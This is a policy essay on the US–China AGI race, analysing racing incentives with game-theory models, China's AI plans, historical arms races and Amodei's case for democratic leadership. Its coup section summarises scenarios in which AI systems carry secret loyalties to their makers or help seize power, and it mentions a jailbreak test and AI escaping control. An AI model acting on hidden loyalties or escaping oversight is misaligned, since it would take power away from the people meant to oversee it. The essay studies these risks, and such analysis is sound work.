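With payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, the countries are in an assurance game. Each prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Then holding back gives us 3p on average, while racing gives us 2p + (1 − p), which is p + 1. Holding back is better when

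3p > p + 1

which means that p must be above one half. Two governments could therefore both regard mutual restraint as the best outcome and still race, because each thought there was only a 40% chance that the other would hold back.

The threshold moves with the payoffs. In general, restraint pays when

p > D / (D + G)

where D is how much better racing is than holding back if the rival races, and G is how much better holding back is if the rival holds back too. In the example both are 1. If racing alone were worth 2.9 instead of 2, G would be only 0.1 and we would need to be 91% sure of the rival. If racing alone were worth nothing, G would be 3 and 25% would be enough. An advocate of restraint can therefore try to show that the rival is more trustworthy than people think or that winning is less valuable than they think.

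These calculations assume that the rival cannot respond to our choice. Suppose instead that it can, and return to the prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and a race between both countries is worth 1. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back if we do, and r the chance that it holds back if we race. Holding back gives us 3q and racing gives us 4r + (1 − r), or 1 + 3r. Holding back is better when

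q − r > 1/3

So even in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint is the better choice if it makes the rival at least 34 percentage points more likely to hold back. The claim that our conduct does not affect the rival's choice means that q and r are equal, and in a prisoner's dilemma the case for racing requires them to be at least fairly close. A 34-point shift is a lot of influence to have over another government, though perhaps not over one racing mainly out of fear.

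### Where the payoffs come from

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives its payoffs from assumptions about AGI instead of choosing them directly. In its model, two identical countries decide at the same moment whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by taking resources away from safety. Exactly one of them will build it and get a benefit A, and the other will get a smaller benefit B by adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of war, misuse or uncontrolled AI.

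By accelerating, a country improves its average payoff by

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

whatever the other does. But if the other country is holding back, accelerating also brings on the cost c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than c, and an assurance game if c is greater than g. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that g is 16. If c is 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone, and both will accelerate. If c is 30, it loses 14 by accelerating alone, and mutual restraint becomes stable.

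In this model, a country that accelerates always gains g, but it also loses c if its rival would have held back. Holding back is therefore the better choice when p, the probability that the rival will hold back, is greater than g/c. With the numbers above, a country needs to be 53% sure that its rival will hold back when c is 30, but only 10% sure when c is 160.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will continue to favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. But they don't estimate A, B, c or x, so we can't use the model to determine whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. The model does show that a country that expects its rival to accelerate should always accelerate too.

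Even this depends on the model's questionable assumption that both countries lose c as soon as either accelerates, even if the careful country gets to AGI first. Suppose instead that they lose c only if a country that accelerated builds the AGI. In the example, a careful country facing a reckless one then has a 30% chance of preventing the danger altogether by winning. It should hold back even against a rival that is certain to race if 0.3c is more than 16, meaning c is above about 53. The original assumption is reasonable for dangers that come from the race itself, such as war, but less so for the danger that a carelessly built system escapes control.

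The same mistake is easier to see in an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which describes a "suicide region" where Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but fear losing the race more. The article argues that ignoring the risk is rational, because the whole world shares the danger of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. But each country still has to count its own destruction, even if everyone else would be destroyed too. It can ignore the danger only if its rival would create just as much of it anyway. If the rival would hold back, the country creates the danger by racing.

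### When each side can see what the other is doing

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer contest, in which the countries choose again every round until one of them builds AGI. Each may threaten to accelerate permanently once it sees the other accelerate. In the case above, g is 16 and c is 10, which is a prisoner's dilemma if the countries choose only once. If there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in any given round, a country that breaks an agreement gets a one-round head start worth 10% of 16, or 1.6, but it also starts a race in which it will eventually lose 10. Leaving aside profits made along the way, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if there is more than a 62.5% chance that AGI arrives before the other side notices and responds.

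Profits may matter a good deal, because companies sell AI long before it becomes AGI. If an accelerating country earns much more from these sales than a restrained one, it has another reason to cheat on an agreement. But two countries that are both racing may earn less than two that both hold back, for instance if they pay inflated prices for the same chips. That would make an agreement easier to keep.

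This result makes inspection more important than goodwill. A government that can detect a secret training project within weeks does not need to like its rival to reach an agreement with it. The result also shows why a very fast takeoff is bad for cooperation. If AI could go from ordinary to overwhelming in a single round, retaliation would come too late for the threat of it to deter anyone.

### The security dilemma

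A country that arms itself for protection can frighten its neighbour into doing the same, leaving both less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the security dilemma, in a 1978 article. Abraham and colleagues explain that it is especially severe when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI is a clear example, since a model that finds weaknesses in American hospitals' software for engineers to fix could also find weaknesses in a Chinese power grid. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead.

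The dilemma can produce a race between countries that would both rather avoid one. In an assurance game, it is enough for each to slightly overestimate how likely the other is to race, even if neither wants domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident that racing changes what a rival believes about its incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves. A Chinese official who hears American leaders talk about winning may decide that mutual restraint is impossible, even if those leaders would have accepted it.

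Even a proposal to slow down can look hostile. When Amodei called for pacing frontier AI in September 2026, he also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese companies. The Chinese analysts Qi interviewed for Global Times saw the whole proposal as an attempt to contain China. One, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, said that American companies all wanted others to slow down while they kept running. Global Times is a state newspaper, so his remarks are better evidence of what Beijing is happy for people to read than of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But the suspicion is understandable, because a front-runner who asks everyone to slow down while trying to cut off the runner-up's supplies is asking the runner-up to accept second place.

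### What China is trying to do

China's national plans put more emphasis on using AI than on building AGI. Its 2017 plan for leadership in AI does not make AGI the end goal. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy, issued in August 2025, is meant to bring AI into industry, science, consumer products, public services and government. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. But in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, told officials to attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI.

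Some Chinese companies are much more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said AGI is his company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI infrastructure over three years. If "China" means these companies, it is trying to build AGI. But American companies have the same ambition, and companies can pursue it for profit even if their government hasn't decided to beat another country.

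So far, the spending figures make a Chinese crash programme look unlikely. Stanford's AI Index counted $9.3 billion of private investment in Chinese AI in 2024, against $109.1 billion in the United States. That comparison leaves out much Chinese state spending, including a 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) national chip fund set up the same year. But advanced chips also go into phones, cars and missiles, so a country might want to make its own whether or not it cared about AGI.

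Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, found that neither official rhetoric nor public evidence about investment supported the idea that China is racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on his work and add that researchers still move between countries and that many leading models are open-weight, which one would not expect in an all-out race. The two reach the same conclusion in a 2026 paper with Rendall, but that paper also draws on Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it adds little independent support.

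The argument from open models is also weaker than it looks. A country in second place gives away less than the leader does when it publishes its work, and it can win customers by offering for free what the leader charges for. JPMorgan, which Qi quotes, says that open-weight Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came close to the American frontier in the summer of 2026 and cost much less to run. A company competing for users would try to release such models, but a company hoping to reach AGI might do so too, and stop publishing once it was ahead.

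China's behaviour over chips is more revealing. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get under American licences, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Yet Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says they have ordered few H200s while they try to develop their own chips, and he thinks they are probably many years behind. A government that expected AGI to decide the world's future by 2028 would surely take every good chip it could get. Turning chips down makes more sense for a government that expects a long competition and fears depending on an enemy. Chinese companies seem to want advanced chips more than their government does, since some rent them in data centres abroad, which the United States moved to restrict in November 2026.

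The Chinese state seems to be trying to spread AI through its economy and become self-sufficient, while a few of its companies try to build AGI. This counts against the first claim in the argument for racing, that the rival is racing now. But this judgement rests on public evidence, and China could change course without announcing it. Aschenbrenner's warning was partly about such a change. He expected China to make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understood what AGI could do. Data centres, power stations and chip factories built for ordinary AI would give that effort a good start.

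### Two rivals that America misjudged

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Many scientists, including refugees from the Nazis, later worked on the American bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first.

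Germany had largely given up on building an atomic bomb by the time the American project reached full scale. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists spent the remaining years on small experiments, mainly aimed at building a reactor. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

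The fear was reasonable in 1939. A Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified a large effort, and the Allies had no good way to find out what Germany was doing. The case shows that a race can continue after the rival has stopped. The two projects were also secret, so neither government could respond to the other's restraint. Today's AI companies release models every few weeks, which gives each country a much better, though incomplete, view of the other.

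In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the United States overestimated a rival that really was building weapons. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts predicted that it would soon have hundreds of these missiles. The highest estimates came from the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Satellite photographs then showed that the gap did not exist. In September 1961 American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The true figure was probably about four, and the United States had several times as many.

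Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union began a huge build-up after backing down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how far American policy caused this. But a country that builds a real lead because it wrongly believes its rival is ahead gives that rival a good reason to catch up.

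Governments often misjudge secret programmes in both directions, and rivals are sometimes stronger than they seem. Just before learning of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the CIA thought 1953 was the most likely date for it. Overestimates carry a particular danger because the response to one can make it come true.

### Whether China would stop

If the United States slowed down, China could overtake it. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" for his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep improving AI, and their government, which wants AI throughout its economy, is unlikely to stop them.

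The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical case for the claim that a rival would carry on. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Abraham and colleagues cite the convention as an example of how rivals can agree to restrain themselves, but it is at least as good an example of how an agreement without inspections can fail. The United States survived this violation because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. If AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage, a country whose rival had secretly broken an agreement would have no comparable deterrent.

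But even a rival that refused to stop might slow down. Chinese developers learn from American models and research, so they would have less to copy if American developers stopped advancing. They would also feel less pressure to hurry. China's 2017 AI plan appeared two months after AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the world's top-ranked Go player at a match in China. Work on the plan began before the match, but many observers think foreign progress made China's leaders take AI more seriously. If so, American conduct affects China's choices.

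Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race against a rival that will race no matter what. They think no real rival fits this description, partly because a country that holds back can still influence the rival's choice in other ways, such as joining others in threatening sanctions. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a 2-point penalty for racing alone would reduce its payoff from 4 to 2. That is less than the payoff for mutual restraint, so the game would become an assurance game. They admit that few people have proposed concrete penalties strong enough to deter a government that expects to dominate the world.

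Another possibility is to threaten to sabotage or attack any project that gets too close to superintelligence, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence. But attacks on data centres would not stop researchers from finding more efficient algorithms, which might eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. If the centres became too secure for hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only way left to attack them, and a government might fire them because of a mistaken report about what was happening inside. The threat would also fail against a rival that did not believe it.

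### The US–China dialogue

The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, while President Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, they announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government used "AI".

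Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent listed his aims for the dialogue in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. These steps would help with the security dilemma, since a government that gets a prompt explanation of a runaway AI agent is less likely to mistake it for an attack. Shared testing methods might also give the two sides a common view of the danger, which Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for cooperation.

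Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails". This was a striking change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not specify what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

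Bessent added that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Xi and President Biden made a similar agreement in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

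None of these understandings limits how fast either country develops AI, and Bessent has said that cooperation on military safeguards would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. For now, the talks are some evidence that each government will listen to the other about the dangers of AI, but they give neither a way to find out whether the other is racing.

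## The argument that democracies must lead

Someone who trusted China to keep an agreement might still want the United States to lead in AI because they thought the world would be better for it. This moral argument for winning is separate from the self-interested argument about a country's own security.

To make the moral argument, an advocate has to show that the Chinese government would misuse powerful AI, and also predict what the United States would do with the same power and what would happen if neither country had it.

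People often use evidence for one argument to support the other. China's treatment of the Uyghurs is a good reason not to want its government to shape the world's future. It is weaker evidence that China threatens American security, because a government can be brutal at home without attacking anyone abroad, and democracies sometimes invade other countries.

### Amodei's case

Amodei and Anthropic have made the moral argument in the most detail. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei expects AI to favour health by default, but sees no strong reason to think it will do the same for democracy. He argues that AI can help both sides of a conflict, and may help dictators more because they rely on propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies must make sure they are ahead when powerful AI arrives.

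Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep the necessary equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, and it would share AI's benefits with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the competition. He hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and many people thought liberal democracy had won for good.

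In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei explains why he fears an authoritarian lead in AI. Today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, whereas AI would not. He also thinks the leader in AI might use it to build better AI and pull further ahead, so an authoritarian country that took the lead might be impossible to catch.

In May 2026 Anthropic added that the political system under which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it. Anthropic wants the United States to lead China by 12 to 24 months. With that lead, China would not match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies time to set the rules.

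### Ruling without soldiers

Dictators depend on other people to carry out their orders, which limits their power, but not reliably. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready, but local officials held them back, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. That spring in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the government found other commanders, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

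Replacing soldiers with machines would require far better robots than today's. Surveillance requires much less progress, since AI can already transcribe and sort enormous numbers of conversations. A government might therefore be able to identify all its opponents long before it could arrest them without human help.

An American lead would delay this kind of repression in China but not prevent it. Anthropic itself forecasts that China would get the same models only a year or two later. Chinese police have already used facial recognition and communications monitoring against the Uyghurs without the world's best AI. To protect Chinese citizens permanently, democracies would have to keep powerful AI from ever reaching China, or China's system of government would have to change. Amodei sometimes goes that far. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the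 inside, and he raises the possibility that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists.

### Whose values AI serves

Americans and Europeans created the internet and the World Wide Web, and many of them expected these inventions to spread freedom. Amodei himself mentions plausible theories that the internet helps authoritarian governments. China's government censors it and uses it to watch people, so where the technology was invented did not determine whose values it would serve.

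AI might be different, because developers train it to refuse certain requests. Anthropic cites an American government test in which researchers used a common trick to get round models' safeguards. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Developers' choices clearly affect what their products will do, but this result is poor evidence about political systems, since an authoritarian government has no more reason than a democratic one to want AI to help criminals. DeepSeek may simply have spent less on safeguards.

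Safeguards also last only as long as the developer controls the model. Anthropic complains that anyone who downloads an open-weight Chinese model can remove its safeguards, but the same is true of open-weight American models. Developers could lose control of closed models too. Amodei worries that undemocratic countries with large data centres could seize them and use the AI inside. An American policy of selling AI to as many countries as possible would put more of it within reach of such governments.

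AI that escaped its makers' control would not serve either side's values. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, says the entente strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical views. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while treating it as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. This isn't quite fair, because Amodei claims that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and that, if they kept control, China could use it to dominate democracies. But an American lead is also valuable only if Americans can control what they build.

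The home country's influence is therefore greatest while a model is closed, controllable and running on domestic computers. It shrinks once others can copy the model or make one nearly as good, which has recently taken months.

### Whether the winner would remain a democracy

Amodei recognises that if AI frees dictators from depending on soldiers, it does the same for elected presidents. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. He compares democracies to an immune system, which we need to fight disease but which can attack the body. He particularly fears that a handful of people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else's cooperation.

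The law may not stop such abuses. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. In the past, the recordings would have been of little use, because nobody could have listened to them all. With AI, the government could use them to work out most citizens' political loyalties.

Amodei would let democracies use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". This rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed more specific safeguards in June 2026. It would make autonomous weapons accountable to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, and ban their use inside the country. It would also stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk, and give anyone facing legal or regulatory action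 a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which a small group could use very advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy:

- A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president.
- The head of an AI company could have its AI build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on until some of them controlled military robots.
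- A few officials or executives could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack the armed forces or plan a takeover.

None of these groups would have to defeat the whole army. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Racing could make a coup more likely. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a hostile rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry and never settles whether they should obey the law or the head of state when the two conflict. Forethought also thinks the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead of all the others. It advises governments not to centralise AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks, and advises developers to share their best systems with several independent bodies. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a crash programme modelled on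 the Manhattan Project. Such a programme might improve security against spies, but it could easily put the most powerful AI in the world under one chain of command.

Suppose that without racing, a democracy has a 60% chance of leading in AI and, if it leads, a 10% chance of becoming a dictatorship. The chance that the leader is a country that stays free is then 54%. If racing raises the democracy's chance of leading to 70% but also raises its chance of then becoming a dictatorship to 25%, the chance of a free leader falls to 52.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a democracy could improve its chance of winning and still make the outcome worse by the standard of the moral argument.

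A larger US lead in AI would also give an American dictator more power. Forethought warns that a successful coup in the leading country could eventually give the plotters control of the rest of the world.

A democracy could also decay without a coup. Amodei argues that governments have to listen to their citizens partly because the economy cannot run without them, and AI could take away that leverage. John D. Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about 2% of American output, or around $600 billion today. Elon Musk had about $700 billion in January 2026, before AI had produced most of its economic effects. Amodei also worries that technology companies are already reluctant to criticise a government whose policies affect their profits.

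Amodei's company, Anthropic, shows how hard it is to arm a democracy within limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and that its model Claude ran on classified networks through partners including Palantir. American immigration authorities use Palantir's software to track migrants. The Decoder sees no outright breach of Amodei's limits, but thinks his products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

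An advocate can reply that the comparison still favours democracies. They have elections, independent courts and several competing AI companies, while China's leaders already run a surveillance state and nobody can vote them out. This is a good reply to the claim that it makes no difference who wins. But it relies on institutions that developed when governments needed millions of people to cooperate. Legislators would have to strengthen those institutions before anyone had overwhelming power, because whoever held that power might stop them.

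### Factories, energy and adoption

Bauschard asks what the leading country would be leading in. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China had AI in more factories, hospitals and vehicles. A higher ranking matters to security only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as breaking into its weapons systems undetected. Fearon pointed out that drones also need factories. They need minerals, electricity and trained workers too, and China produces more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods.

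Amodei thinks enough intelligence would overcome such disadvantages. He imagines a country with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses that could assign 10 million of them to making drones, 10 million to weapons research and 10 million to military strategy. An opponent three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing American marines from the Second World War. But the marines' rifles came from factories, and a country that already had many factories could start by improving them.

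According to Anthropic, the government that controls a new model can put the model's military abilities into use within weeks. This is plausible for finding weaknesses in software, or for improving the programs that steer existing drones. But Anthropic also reports that the Chinese army is buying AI for its drones, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If those models work well enough, an army can benefit from AI without having the best models.

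Anthropic accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting AI faster. The company could answer that this is why it wants a lead of one or two years instead of a few months. Nobody has measured how large a lead in models would make up for slower adoption.

The United States has some physical advantages too. Bauschard cites estimates that it has more than ten times as many data centres as China. A lead in models probably helps most in work that is nearly all software, such as hacking and surveillance, and least in a long war that uses up weapons faster than either side can replace them.

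### How the argument looks from abroad

Chinese leaders could understand Amodei's plan correctly and still feel threatened by it. He wants a militarily superior coalition to isolate its worst adversaries until they give up competing, and to help weaken their governments from within. Li Yong, a trade researcher whom Qi interviewed for Global Times, said that American executives and politicians both see AI as the key to preserving American hegemony. Another, Zhou Mi, said that Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others. Chinese leaders could reach the same conclusion from reading Amodei's essays.

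Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics said that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The danger would be greatest just before the United States achieved dominance, because China could still act then and would lose most by waiting.

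The United States could reduce this danger without giving up its advantage in chips. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei's call for export controls but doubts that an aggressively adversarial attitude will lead to good outcomes. A government can refuse to sell chips to a rival without suggesting that the rival's political system has no future.

For people in India, Brazil or Kenya, the important comparison is how each winner would treat foreigners. Democracy mainly protects people who can vote. Britain gave all adults the vote in 1928 but ruled India until 1947. A critic in the magazine Current Affairs rejects Amodei's picture of good democracies restraining bad autocracies, and accuses the American government of having just invaded one country and trying to starve another into submission.

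Other countries might still prefer an American lead. American journalists and courts can expose what their government does abroad, and Anthropic points out that China has sold surveillance technology to other autocrats. But many countries might prefer two competing suppliers to a single winner, whether American or Chinese, because they could bargain with both. Anthropic warns that if Chinese data centres spread around the world, Beijing would gain significant influence over the countries that used them. American data centres would give Washington the same kind of influence.

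Amodei made his coalition more inviting in the June essay. Members would share chips and the benefits of AI while keeping full authority over their own affairs. Countries that were not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. But he also wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. A country that could not make its own chips would have little choice but to join, and its position would depend on the members that could make them.

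### Whether a lead helps diplomacy

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks the talks will go best if the United States has a large advantage. A leader has more to offer, including chips and access to better models, and its threats carry more weight.

The Cold War offers some support for this view. In 1983 NATO began to deploy new medium-range missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet ones. The Soviet Union walked out of talks, but four years later it agreed to a treaty that eliminated both sides' missiles of this type. The change of Soviet leader in 1985 helped, but Moscow might have conceded much less if NATO had deployed no missiles to trade.

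On the other hand, the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had caught up. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed while it alone had atomic bombs, failed. A country that is far behind has good reason to reject a freeze, which would make its inferiority permanent.

In the 1987 treaty, the United States gave up the missiles it had just deployed. Anthropic wants to "lock in" the American lead, but a government cannot bargain with an advantage it refuses to reduce. The United States could still offer trade, medicines or help with safety. But to get China to accept limits on AI, it would probably have to accept limits on its own AI too, or let China catch up somewhat.

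### Preventing, leading and dominating

People who say that democracies must win may have any of three aims.

| Aim | What democracies need | What an authoritarian rival can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent an authoritarian monopoly | To stay close enough to the frontier that no authoritarian state can dominate them | Defend itself, and perhaps lead by a little |
| Hold a lead | To stay ahead year after year | Defend itself |
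| Dominate | To get so far ahead that the rival cannot resist | Only what the winner allows |

Democracies can prevent an authoritarian monopoly even if they are behind in AI, as long as the gap is too small for the country ahead to dominate the other. To hold a lead, they have to be ahead by any amount. To dominate, they have to be far enough ahead to pass that same threshold.

If G is 36 months, with Amodei's comparison with the swordsmen as a rough guide, democracies with a seven-month lead could lose 43 months relative to China before China could dominate them. They would have to gain another 29 months to dominate China. If G is only 12 months, they have a margin of 19 months and are 5 months short of domination. In both cases they can prevent an authoritarian monopoly without dominating anyone. Bauschard rejects the pursuit of an overwhelming advantage but still wants democracies to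 be strong enough to deter attacks and defend themselves.

Since nobody knows G, a cautious government might want to stay ahead as insurance. But the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic recommends would amount to domination if G were 10 and fall well short of it if G were 36. American officials might sincerely regard the lead as insurance while Chinese officials, guessing a lower G, regarded it as an attempt to rule them.

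A very fast intelligence explosion could make G as small as a few weeks. Almost any lead would then let its holder dominate, so democracies that relied on competing might have to come first to prevent an authoritarian monopoly. Amodei has this case in mind when he says that no authoritarian country must be the first to use AI to improve AI. Even then, democracies would need the ability to dominate only if they had no other way to stop their rival. An agreement not to start such an explosion would also prevent the monopoly, if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

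Amodei also objects that a balance of power would not help people who live under dictators. As in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, several powers might be unable to conquer one another while each used AI to crush dissent at home. This is a serious moral objection to settling for a balance. But freeing those people by force would mean overthrowing a government with nuclear weapons and deciding who should rule 1.4 billion people, none of whom could vote in the countries making the decision.

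## The argument that a lead buys time for safety

A country with no wish to dominate anyone might still want a long lead in AI, because it could use the time to make its systems safe. A developer with a rival close behind has to choose between careful testing and coming first, while one that is two years ahead can stop for a year to test and still come first.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He expects the greatest danger during an intelligence explosion, when developers will have to control systems much smarter than themselves. They might need to stop for six months partway through, or move much of their computing power from improving AI to aligning it. The United States could "cash in" part of a two-year lead to do this, but he thinks that with only two months it would have no margin and would almost certainly keep racing.

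Anthropic gave a similar warning in May 2026. It argued that if Chinese companies stay close behind or draw level, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without sensible precautions, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

The argument makes five assumptions:

1. The leader is well ahead of its nearest rival, and not only of the rival it fears most.
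2. The lead survives theft and copying.
3. The leader recognises the moment when it ought to stop.
4. It then stops.
5. The time it gains is enough to make its systems safe.

How the leader gets ahead also matters. Suppose a country will reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and its rival in 26. If the country hurries and gets there in 18 months, it can pause for eight months before the rival catches up, but it still has only 26 months in total for safety work, and it has rushed through the first 18. If it instead delays the rival until month 32, for instance by withholding chips, it can also pause for eight months, and it has 32 months in total. Slowing the rival therefore adds time for safety work, while speeding up the leader only moves that time to a later stage. If the rival speeds up too, both countries have less of it.

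### A model of cutting corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how leads affect safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (written in 2013, published in a journal in 2016). In their model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (perfect safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

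The teams' enmity, e, is how much they mind losing to each other. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The teams don't care who wins safely if e is 0, while losing to another team is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the most capable team is ahead of the next by Δ. The leader would like to be very careful, because it gains nothing by winning easily. But if it is too careful, the second team can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ in order to win. Its payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The second team will overtake if

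s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which means that s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or perfect safety if its lead is larger than e.

In this model, safety is proportional to the lead, as Aschenbrenner's argument requires. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the risk of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 cuts the risk to 40%, but so does halving the enmity to 0.5 while the lead stays the same. A government that widens its lead by treating its rival as an enemy could therefore raise enmity enough to cancel the safety it gains.

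Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also consider teams that know less. If n teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne). If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses c/(ne − e + 1). In both cases, a team chooses perfect safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the average risk of disaster from these formulas when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

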